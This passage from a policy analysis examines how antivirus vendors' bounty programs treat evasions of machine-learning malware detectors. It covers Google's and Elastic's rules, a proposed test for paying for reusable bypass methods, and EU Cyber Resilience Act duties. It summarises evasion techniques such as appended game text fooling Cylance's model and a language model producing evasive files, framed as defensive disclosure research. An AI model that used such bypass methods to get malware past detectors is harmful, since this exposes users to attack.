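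Until October 12, 2026, ThreatDown was part of the Malwarebytes bounty program. Only flaws that let an attacker run code remotely in Malwarebytes products, or that exposed private user information on its website, qualified under Malwarebytes' guidelines. On November 24, ThreatDown moved its bounty program to Bugcrowd and made it private, so outsiders cannot read the scope.

| Vendor | Rules as of | Undetected malware | Engine bypasses | Model flaws | Top reward |
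|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESET | July 2026 | Excluded if a signature can cover it | Local ones excluded | Not mentioned | "Goodie bag" |
| Kaspersky | April 2024 | Excluded; separate email address | Local ones excluded, perhaps only with administrator rights | Not mentioned | $20,000, or $100,000 for one kind of attack |
| SentinelOne | June 2026 | Excluded | Excluded as detection misses | Not mentioned | $8,000 |
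| Palo Alto Networks | August 2026 | Excluded for a "specific instance" | General methods not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not published |
| Bitdefender | November 2025 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | $15,000 on Bugcrowd |
| Microsoft (Defender) | December 2025 | Not mentioned | Excluded if only the local machine is affected | Not mentioned | $20,000 |
| CrowdStrike | August 2026 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | $5,000 in an undated copy |
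| Sophos | 2026 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | $80,000 |
| Trend Micro | February 2020 | Not mentioned | Only authentication bypasses mentioned | Not mentioned | Varies by type of flaw |
| ThreatDown | November 2026 | Rules not public | Rules not public | Rules not public | Not public |

The Kaspersky and Trend Micro rules are old, and either company may have changed them. If a vendor does not mention evasions, a researcher has to submit one to find out whether the vendor will pay for it.

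### Google's clause on misclassification

In October 2023 Google published criteria for bug reports about its AI products, including a category for inputs that make a model produce a "highly unexpected output". Google accepted such a report if an attacker could "reliably trigger a misclassification in a security control" and exploit it maliciously or for gain. It rejected reports of misclassifications that offered no convincing way to harm Google or its users.

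This is close to a bounty for reusable model bypasses. The word "reliably" excludes one-off evasions, and "security control" excludes errors in models that have no security role, such as photo labeling. A repeatable way to get malicious attachments past Gmail's filter would presumably have qualified.

The clause was still in Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* in March 2025. That program pays for methods of misusing a product's features on a large scale, not for reports of single cases. In Google's example, it would pay for a technique that gets large numbers of fake Google Maps reviews past its abuse detection, but not for a report that one business seems to have fake ratings.

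Google set the reward by rating an attack's probability and impact, each as high, medium or low. An attack rated high on both could earn up to $13,337, one rated medium on both earned $1,337, and one rated low on both earned only public credit. Probability depended on what the attacker needed beforehand and how likely the victim was to notice, and impact depended on the possible harm and the number of users at risk. Both ratings can be applied to an evasion, even though an evasion gives the attacker no new privileges.

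In October 2025 Google started a separate bounty program for AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, Google moved AI issues there from its abuse program. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists the attacks the program covers, such as changing a victim's data, leaking sensitive information and stealing a model's parameters. Misclassification in a security control is not on the list. If a bypass led to one of the listed harms, Google might still pay for that harm.

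Google has therefore probably dropped the clause from its AI program. It may not have meant to exclude evasions, since it was also trying to simplify its rules. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* quotes two Google managers who admitted that the scope of AI rewards "wasn't always clear". The abuse program might still accept a method for beating a filter, because the Maps example does not depend on the AI criteria, but it is unclear whether that program has kept the old clause.

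Google had paid more than $430,000 for flaws in AI products by October 2025, but the coverage does not break the total down by category. The clause shows that a large company promised to pay for evasions, but it does not show that anyone was paid for one.

### Elastic's offer for evading its rules

From January 28 to September 1, 2025, Elastic offered bounties for evading the behavior rules in its Windows product. The offer did not target a trained model, but Elastic still had to decide which missed attacks to pay for.

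The attack had to start with a user downloading a single file with a web browser and opening it. The file could be a shortcut or a script, for example, but not an ordinary program. The researcher then had to get a program of the attacker's choice running within five minutes. The user could click through any Windows warnings, and a restart was allowed.

Elastic then rated the attack's severity by the alerts it set off. An attack that set off no alerts counted as medium severity, and one that set off only low-severity alerts counted as low. Elastic left the high and critical levels blank, so even an unnoticed attack could not earn more than a medium reward. An attack that evaded one rule but set off others was not a full bypass.

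In this test, an alert from any part of Elastic's product could reduce the reward or rule it out, so Elastic did not have to speculate about whether another part would have raised one. This avoids the "other layers" argument that Cylance relied on in 2019. The test probably included Elastic's malware model, since an alert from that model would also have counted.

Elastic excluded a long list of techniques. Most of the exclusions fall into a few groups:

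- attacks that need administrator rights, unpatched systems or unusual conditions
- attacks that need more than about two clicks from the user
- well-documented techniques without a new element
- techniques that rely on delays, or on writing only small amounts of data into another program's memory
- techniques that rely on exceptions written into the rules

The last exclusion was necessary because Elastic publishes its rules, including the exceptions that prevent false alarms. Anyone can read an exception and build an attack that fits it. Elastic preferred submissions that combined several bypasses, partly to avoid paying for attacks based only on those exceptions. The game text that Skylight added to malware also exploited an exception, but Cylance's model had learned that exception from examples and nobody could look it up.

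The exclusions limited the number of payable reports, and Elastic could reasonably refuse to pay for techniques it already knew. But attackers could still use those techniques. A well-documented technique that still works may be more dangerous to customers than a new one, because more attackers know it.

### What followed at Elastic

In August 2025 a researcher publicly claimed to have found a serious vulnerability in Elastic's endpoint product. Elastic replied that the same person had sent it several reports claiming to run code remotely and bypass behavior rules, but that the reports "lacked evidence of reproducible exploits". It told customers they did not need to do anything and said it was engaging a neutral third party to review the finding. This is Elastic's account, but its bounty offer had required reproducible results from the beginning.

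On August 22, 2025, Elastic published a version of its general bounty policy that excluded findings requiring administrator privileges, which the April version had not excluded. Its offer for rule evasions already had this exclusion, so the new text may only have extended an existing practice to the rest of the program. It is unclear whether the dispute influenced the change.

Elastic called the offer's seven months an "incubation period" and planned to change the scope over time. It does not appear to have published how many evasions it paid for or announced a successor. Its general policy omitted rule evasions in 2026, but it also omitted them in April 2025, when the offer was open, so the omission does not prove that the offer ended. Other vendors whose main rules omit evasions could also have separate offers.

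### The case for excluding evasions

Vendors have good reasons not to pay for every malicious file their detectors miss. The model that Joyce and colleagues trained missed about 16,700 in a single test. At Bitdefender's minimum payment of $100 per vulnerability, a vendor would have paid $1.67 million for those files and learned little from them.

New evasive files are also cheap to make. Outflank's language model succeeds about 8% of the time, so one evasive file takes 12.5 attempts on average and costs less than 13 cents. If a vendor paid $100 for each such file, people would make them just to collect the bounty.

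Many programs try to prevent this by paying per cause instead of per report. SentinelOne, for example, pays one bounty for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying issue. The rule works well when one faulty line of code causes ten crashes. But with a trained model, it may be impossible to tell whether ten evasive files share a cause, so the vendor and the researcher could argue about every payment.

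Severity is also difficult to judge, because several vendors base rewards on CVSS, which gives very different scores for fooled models. Under the undated copy of CrowdStrike's rules, the Proofpoint flaw, scored at 3.7, would earn $250, while the 10.0 that Spring and colleagues calculated for fooled neural networks in general would earn $5,000. Google rates probability and impact instead, which would also produce disagreements but does not require anyone to decide whether a wrong verdict is a loss of integrity.

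The most recent objection is the number of reports written with AI. Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* says the company received more than 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. An engineer needs 30 to 60 minutes to check a typical report, so checking them all by hand would take roughly 700 to 1,400 hours. Sophos describes one report so convincing that its engineers spent part of a weekend trying to reproduce the flaw before they found that the whole report was fabricated. Sophos also notes that the software project cURL stopped paying for reports in January 2026.

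AI also makes reports cheaper to check. Elastic built a system that assesses a typical report for about $2, and its assessments matched the decisions of Elastic's engineers on 85% of 764 past reports. A person still makes every final decision, which seems wise, since a 15% error rate would mean about 200 wrong decisions in half a year. Even so, the volume of reports is a weaker reason to exclude evasions than it seems. A vendor can test a claimed evasion by running the file against the product, which is easier to automate than checking a complicated argument about access rights.

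### The case for including them

The arguments against paying for evasions mostly apply to individual malware samples that a product misses. A method that hides most malware from a product is much rarer, and a vendor learns more from it. In 2019 a Bitdefender representative made the same distinction when arguing that Zoller should receive a bounty.

Bounties also affect what researchers look for. Sophos offers up to $80,000 for a way to run code on a customer's machine but states no price for an evasion, so a researcher will sensibly look for the former. Vendors need those reports, but attackers also work on evasion, and outside researchers have less reason to find evasions first if nobody pays for them.

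Paying for reports also gives a vendor some control over publication. Kaspersky does not reward a report if the researcher has disclosed any part of it to someone else. This gives researchers a reason to wait for a fix before publishing, but not when they have found an evasion that the program doesn't pay for. Payment alone might not have changed Skylight's decision to publish its bypass of Cylance's detector, since Skylight did not consider the bypass a software vulnerability. But if Cylance had published a bounty scope that included such bypasses, Skylight would at least have known that Cylance wanted to hear about them.

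Someone could use an evasion in attacks and then sell it to the vendor. Sophos suspects that something similar may have happened with an ordinary firewall flaw in 2022. It paid $20,000 for the report and later found that attackers had been exploiting the flaw before the submission, but it could not prove a connection. Every bounty program carries this risk, so it is no reason to single out evasions, though a vendor should check its records for earlier use of any method it buys.

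Finally, a vendor can pay for an evasion without calling it a vulnerability. Google distinguishes vulnerabilities, which require a fix, from abuse risks, which are often inherent in a product's features, and pays for both. A security vendor could accept that its detector will always miss something and still pay to learn about the worst methods. Researchers would then be paid without first having to establish that an evasion deserves a CVE ID.

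### A rule that pays for methods

A vendor could build on Google's demand for reliability and Elastic's test of the whole product. One possible rule, with invented numbers, has six parts:

1. The finder submits a procedure or tool and names the product version it defeats. A finished malicious file is not enough.
2. The vendor applies the procedure to 200 malicious files that this version detects and that the finder has not seen. The procedure gets up to ten attempts per file.
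3. As a control, the vendor makes trivial random changes to the same files, also with up to ten attempts each.
4. A file counts as a success only if it still works as malware and the full product, at its default settings, neither blocks it nor raises an alert.
5. The vendor pays if the procedure's success rate is at least 20 percentage points above the control's.
6. The vendor pays once for each method. It pays again only if the method still works after the vendor has announced a fix.

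The control is necessary because almost any change to a file defeats a signature that matches its exact contents, and the finder should not earn a bounty for that. The four invented reports below show how the rule would work if trivial changes got 20 of the 200 files past the product.

| Report | Files past the product | Advantage over control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One missed file, no procedure | Not tested | None | Goes to the address for samples |
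| A tool that repacks programs | 30 of 200 (15%) | 5 points | No bounty |
| Added text that misleads the model | 170 of 200 (85%) | 75 points | Bounty |
| A fabricated report | 0 of 200 (0%) | None | Rejected without human work |

The ten attempts matter because attackers can retry with little effort. A tool that succeeds on 8% of attempts would fail the 20-point test with one attempt per file, but with ten independent attempts it would get about 57% of the files past the product and qualify.

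The rule deals with most of the objections to paying for evasions. The number of missed files no longer matters, variants of one method earn a single payment, and a made-up report fails an automatic test. Sophos has proposed a similar test for bug reports in general, in which the vendor replays the researcher's demonstration on a clean copy of the product before anyone reads the report. The vendor could also base the reward on the measured success rate, although it would still have to judge how much harm the method could do.

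The vendor and the finder would not have to agree on the cause before the vendor paid. Zoller's malformed archives, for example, would probably pass the test whether the parser or a model had failed, and the vendor could investigate afterward.

The rule has weaknesses. An expert who alters each file by hand may have a real method that no tool can reproduce. The vendor also chooses the 200 files and could pick ones that are hard to hide, so a bounty platform or another neutral party should hold them. The finder has to hand over a working attack tool, and some vendors may not want one. Kaspersky, for example, refuses to reward complete exploits. A vendor that retrains a cloud model every week would have to keep the old version long enough to test the report against it.

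## Who must fix a bypass

A reusable model bypass creates three separate duties: repairing the detector, telling customers, and limiting the harm until the repair arrives. A vendor can perform one and neglect the others. In 2019 Bitdefender repaired Zoller's BZ2 flaw without telling customers. Proofpoint later told customers how to limit the harm from a copied model but announced no repair to the model.

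### Dividing the duties

Whoever can change the faulty part of a detector is responsible for fixing it. For a trained model, that is normally the company that has the training data. The company that sold the product, which may be a different one, is responsible for telling customers about the bypass. Several parties can limit harm at the same time. For example, a vendor can ship a temporary signature while a customer tightens settings.

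| Party | Repair | Tell | Limit harm meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product vendor | Fixes its own model and code | Its customers | Temporary signatures, safer default settings |
| Supplier of a licensed engine | Fixes the engine | Every company that licenses it | Temporary signatures that licensees can pass on |
| Reseller | Delivers the supplier's fix | Its customers | Advice on settings |
| Customer | Installs the fix | The vendor, if malware gets through | Stricter settings, another layer of defense |
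| Nobody in particular (a flaw all such models share) | Open research | A coordinator such as CERT/CC | Each vendor and customer separately |

Individual vendors are still responsible for fixing what they can in their own models, despite the problem in the last row. Cylance could not make all neural networks immune to manipulation, but it could reduce the weight its own model gave to text from one game. For the work that no vendor is responsible for, Musser and colleagues recommend public money for open-source security tools, and government test beds or audits to check how secure AI models are.

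### One engine under many brands

Some antivirus brands license their engine from another company, so a repair has to pass from that company to each brand. *Bitdefender Generic Malformed Archive Bypass (BZ2)* (Zoller, 2020) quotes Bitdefender as saying that the flaw affected its own products "as well as all products using our engines". Zoller named 11 other brands, including G-DATA, eScan and Tencent, and credited the list to the testing institute AV-TEST. The flaw was a parser evasion, but a repaired machine-learning model in a licensed engine would have to reach the brands in the same way.

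Zoller advised customers of those brands to ask their own vendor whether it had the fix. Customers could not easily check for themselves, because Bitdefender had not published which engine versions were affected.

Even a supplier that wants to publish a bypass can put customers at risk by doing so too early. Suppose it repairs its engine on day 0. Brand A delivers the new engine on day 1, brand B delivers it on day 14 after testing, and brand C waits for its next release on day 60. If the supplier explains the bypass publicly on day 1, attackers can use that explanation against brand B's customers for another 13 days and brand C's for another 59. The supplier should tell all its licensees privately on day 0 and hold back the technical details from the public. It can publish a short notice early, so that brand C's customers know to take precautions and brand C has a reason to hurry.

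Companies that sell someone else's detector or build it into their products can help customers respond to a bypass. BD could not repair the Cylance model on its medical workstations, but it told hospitals in a 2019 bulletin which of its devices were affected, which Cylance probably could not have done.

### When "use another layer" moves the burden

In its 2019 note on Cylance, CERT/CC advised developers of security products to keep using signatures and rules alongside the machine-learning model, and to test the model with public toolkits that generate evasive inputs, such as CleverHans and Foolbox. It advised deployers to check files with another system as well, such as a web proxy, an email server or a network monitor.

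The advice to developers leaves the work and expense of a fix with the vendor, while the advice to deployers shifts some of both to the customer, who has to buy and run a second product. A hospital with security staff may be able to do this, but a home user usually can't put a proxy in front of a laptop.

I would not call this unfair in every case, since no vendor can promise a perfect detector.

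It matters whether advice not to rely on a single defense comes with a repair or replaces one. CERT/CC gave this advice alongside Cylance's patch, to cover whatever the patch had missed. Avira refused to change its engine for one of Zoller's archives, partly on the grounds that customers should not rely on a gateway alone. Avira could have repaired that flaw, so its refusal left the risk with customers who had only the gateway.

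A second layer also has to miss different files from the first. Suppose a trick gets 80% of altered files past a company's email gateway, and the desktop product uses an unrelated engine that misses 5% of them. If the misses are independent, about 4% pass both. If both products use the same licensed engine, nearly 80% may pass both, and the company has paid for a second product that adds little protection. To avoid this, customers need to know whose engine each brand uses.

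In *Securing AI*, Lohn and Hoffman (2022) expect responsibility to shift from vendors toward users because vendors may be "unable or unwilling" to patch their models. A vendor that cannot repair a model can fairly ask customers to help limit the harm, provided it tells them about the problem. But a vendor that merely finds the repair too expensive is saving money by leaving customers to deal with the harm.

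### What EU law counts as a vulnerability

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) is making many of these duties legally binding. It covers hardware and software sold in the EU that connect to a device or network. Vendors have had to report attacks since September 11, 2026, and must repair flaws and publish information about them from December 11, 2027.

The Act defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" of a product that a cyber threat can exploit. Unlike CERT/CC's definition, it does not mention a security policy, and unlike the CVE Program's, it has no special rule for imperfect detection. A reusable model bypass probably qualifies, because a model that lets most malware through after one repeatable change is clearly susceptible to that change.

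But a missed sample might also qualify as a vulnerability. The Act also requires products to reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities, meaning ones an adversary could effectively use in practice. Read literally, the two provisions could ban every learned detector, because all of them are known to miss some malware.

The Act avoids this result by tying the requirement to the manufacturer's risk assessment. Under a March 2026 draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)*, manufacturers should weigh a flaw's severity, exploitability and potential impact before deciding whether they can sell the product. A vendor could therefore accept missing 1% of ordinary malware but still have to deal with a trick that raises the miss rate to 80%.

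The draft also explains when a flaw counts as "known". A listing in a public database such as the CVE List is enough, and a researcher's private report or prominent coverage in reliable media may be too. A vendor therefore could not keep a bypass from counting as known just by refusing it a CVE ID. The Cylance bypass never had one, but Vice reported it on the day Skylight published its findings. The manufacturer still gets some time to check whether a reported flaw is real and affects its product.

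The European Commission approved its guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act on July 27, 2026, and formal adoption was to follow once all the translations were ready, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA*. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11, 2026* (2026) notes that the guidance is not binding, but that enforcement authorities are expected to consult it. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle whether a model bypass is a vulnerability under the Act.

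### What manufacturers will have to do

If a bypass counts, the Act covers all three duties:

| Duty | What the manufacturer must do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | Remedy vulnerabilities without delay, in relation to the risk, including through security updates | December 11, 2027 |
| Tell everyone | Once an update is available, publish a description of the flaw, the affected product, the severity and how to fix it | December 11, 2027 |
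| Tell affected users | Inform them when attackers have exploited the flaw | September 11, 2026 |
| Limit harm | Tell those users, where necessary, what they can do to reduce the impact | September 11, 2026 |

The requirement to publish would rule out permanent silent fixes. A manufacturer may delay publication in justified cases, but only until users have had a chance to install the patch. In 2019, Bitdefender reasoned that a flaw needed no advisory because the company did not consider it a vulnerability. Under the Act, whether a flaw is a vulnerability would depend on the Act's definition rather than the company's.

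The European Union requires manufacturers to "address and remediate" vulnerabilities in relation to the risks, but does not specify how much harder a repaired model must be to fool. A vendor might add one signature and argue that it has complied, even if the same method still works with different material.

The repair duty may not apply to older products for some time. For products already on the market before December 11, 2027, most requirements apply only after a "substantial modification". The Commission's draft treats all copies of a downloadable program as reaching the market when the vendor first offers it. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act European Commission finalises guidance* explains that updates usually do not count as substantial if they don't change the product's purpose or add new risks. A vendor that released an antivirus program in November 2027 and then only retrained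 its model might therefore have no repair duty until it made a larger change.

Whether the Act applies also depends on where the model runs. The Act covers cloud processing that an installed product needs for one of its functions, if the manufacturer designed the processing or had it designed. This would normally include the cloud models behind an installed antivirus program. According to Addleshaw Goddard, software that runs remotely and that users only access is not a product under the Act, unless it supports one. A purely hosted email filter could therefore fall outside the Act, even if it used the same model as an installed filter.

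A technical standard may make the requirements more concrete. Springlex (2025), which reproduces the EU's product descriptions, lists software that "searches for, removes, or quarantines malicious software" as a separate category. In July, the European standards body ETSI published a draft standard for this category, *Cybersecurity requirements for software that searches for, removes, or quarantines malicious software* (2026), and public comment closed on October 8. Once the EU formally cites such a standard, a manufacturer that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. A standard could therefore set a limit that antivirus vendors have not published themselves, such as how often altered files may get past a detector after a given amount of effort.

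### The duty to report attacks

Manufacturers must already report an "actively exploited vulnerability", which requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the exploitation, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or other mitigation becomes available. The reports go through a shared platform to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. If the manufacturer does not inform users in time, the national team may do so.

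A researcher's demonstration does not trigger the reporting duty. If the duty had existed in July 2019, Skylight's tests alone would not have required Cylance to report anything, because they were not an attack. If criminals had then added the game text to ransomware, Cylance would have had a day after learning of it to send the warning, assuming that the bypass counted as a vulnerability.

The vendor may see only a missed sample. A customer sends in a malicious file, and an analyst adds a signature without investigating why the model passed it. The vendor then has evidence of an attack but doesn't recognize the method, so it may not be "aware" that anyone has exploited a vulnerability. A vendor that investigates its misses carefully will therefore have more to report than one that does not. Reporting every miss would be no better, since a vendor that received 300 missed samples a day would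 send 300 early warnings, and the important ones would be hard to find.

Manufacturers must also report severe incidents that affect a product's security. The European Union counts an incident as severe if, among other things, it has led to malicious code running on a user's network, which any successful evasion could do. But the incident must also affect the product's ability to protect data or functions, and a vendor could argue that a detector that only gave a wrong verdict is still working as before.

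According to Addleshaw Goddard, the duty continues after a manufacturer stops supporting a product. It does not cover attacks the manufacturer knew about before September 11, 2026, but it does cover a flaw the manufacturer knew about earlier if it first learns of an attack on or after that date.

### Who is responsible for a licensed engine

Under the Act, a company that sells a product under its own name is a manufacturer, even if somebody else developed the product. An antivirus company therefore cannot leave its duties to the supplier of its engine. If it finds a vulnerability in the engine, it must tell the supplier and deal with the vulnerability in its own product. If it develops a fix, it must share the fix with the supplier.

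A supplier that sells its engine separately is also a manufacturer, so the supplier and the brand that licenses the engine can both be responsible for the same flaw. This makes sense because the supplier can repair the engine and the brand can reach the customers. But a brand usually cannot retrain a licensed model, so if the supplier refuses to act, the brand may have to turn on other defenses or replace the engine.

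A shop that only resells the product has a smaller role. It must promptly tell the manufacturer when it learns of a vulnerability, and alert the authorities if the cybersecurity risk is significant.

Official explanations differ on when a brand must report an attack that exploits a licensed engine. In *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), NCSC Ireland, the country's cybersecurity agency, tells the final manufacturer to report once it confirms that its product is affected. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the Commission's guidance requires a report only if attackers have exploited the flaw in the manufacturer's own product. If criminals use a bypass against one of twelve brands that share an engine, the Commission's guidance does not require the other eleven to report it, although they must still handle the flaw once the handling duties apply to them. Each of the eleven may have to report under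 the Irish guidance as soon as it confirms that its own product has the flaw.

### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act explicitly addresses model evasion, but only for systems the Act classes as high-risk. It requires measures, where appropriate, against inputs designed to make a model err. High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring but not malware detection, so an ordinary antivirus product is unlikely to fall under Article 15.

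Some products will fall under both the European Union's AI Act and its Cyber Resilience Act. A high-risk product counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if it meets those of the Cyber Resilience Act and its maker documents this. The AI Act's separate requirements on accuracy and robustness still apply.

### Disclosure designed for models

Lohn and Hoffman argue that disclosure practices rely too heavily on patches. They cite a competition to protect image classifiers in which the winning entry's accuracy fell from 79% to 62%, and altered images still fooled it more than half the time. They want disclosures to emphasize ways of limiting harm and to inform users as well as vendors. Otherwise, people may keep a flaw secret because no patch exists. The British government, for instance, does not disclose flaws in software it considers "vulnerable-by-design". This policy could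 leave users of many models unaware of the risk.

This is good advice for malware detectors, but customers can do little with a warning that doesn't specify a product, setting or date. Home users may have no option except to change products.

Lohn and Hoffman also want more disclosures to include working attacks, because security teams often cannot tell from a version number whether a customized model is vulnerable. They consider this less risky than it is for ordinary software because attacks on models tend to be unreliable. In their example, a pattern painted on a missile launcher fails if a camera recognizes the launcher in a single frame. But a malicious file may need to get past a detector only once. Skylight's method was reliable, and CERT/CC thought unsophisticated attackers could use it. Most Cylance customers could have learned from a version number whether they were vulnerable.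 In a case like this, the finder could give the working attack to the vendor, its licensees and an independent tester, and share the test result with customers.

In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) propose a separate process for "flaws", which they define as unexpected behavior outside a model's stated intent and scope. Vendors would publish that intent and scope in an extended version of the model card, a standard document that describes a model. An automated process would help verify reports, and an independent panel would settle disputes.

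They use a spam filter to explain which reports are worth making. A report of one missed email has little value, because users expect mistakes and the vendor may only need to add an example to its training data. Even a report of thousands of missed emails may not be much more useful. A report becomes valuable when it describes an easy way to get past the filter. This is close to the distinction between a missed sample and a reusable model bypass, and it doesn't require deciding whether the bypass is a vulnerability.

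A panel could have helped in 2019, when Bitdefender first accepted Zoller's reports as vulnerabilities and then changed its mind. The published scope would also put in writing a promise that antivirus vendors rarely write down. However, the vendor would write the scope and could exclude files altered to avoid detection. Cattell and colleagues propose expanding a model's scope to include common uses that its makers did not foresee. A panel could likewise expand a detector's scope to include attacks that every antivirus vendor should foresee, but vendors would have to agree to follow its decisions.

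Evidence is another obstacle. Cattell and colleagues, writing about content moderation, warn that a vendor might reject a valid report on statistical grounds that nobody outside can verify. Cylance's unexplained 50% success rate shows that the same can happen with malware. A panel would need access to the product and the test files as well as each side's figures.

### Sharing information about attacks

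Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* (2026) supports the White House's proposal, made in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, for a US center for sharing information about threats to AI. The company also wants the CVE Program to cover risks such as poisoned training data and models with hidden backdoors. It argues that new standards will be adopted fastest if they build on systems people already use.

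Some evasions, such as those of Yang and colleagues, work on several products, so a vendor that learned of one could warn other vendors before attackers tried it on them. Musser and colleagues also recommend sharing information, but among organizations that deploy AI, which would let customers compare what has got past their detectors.

Palo Alto Networks mentions evasion only briefly in its proposal, despite the title, and concentrates on poisoned data and attacks that extract information from models. It also places attacks on models outside the CVE Program's traditional scope, although the fooled models in Face ID and Windows Hello received CVE IDs. Under the company's own rules, reports of missed attacks go to customer support, so a report of a general evasion method might never reach the people who would share it.

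Vendors may also hesitate to tell competitors how to defeat their products, and telling more companies increases the risk of a leak. A center could reduce both problems by first naming the affected engine and sharing the defensive steps, then giving the method only to companies that need it to test a repair. It should also notify brands that license their engines from other vendors, because they may otherwise be the last to learn that their customers are exposed.
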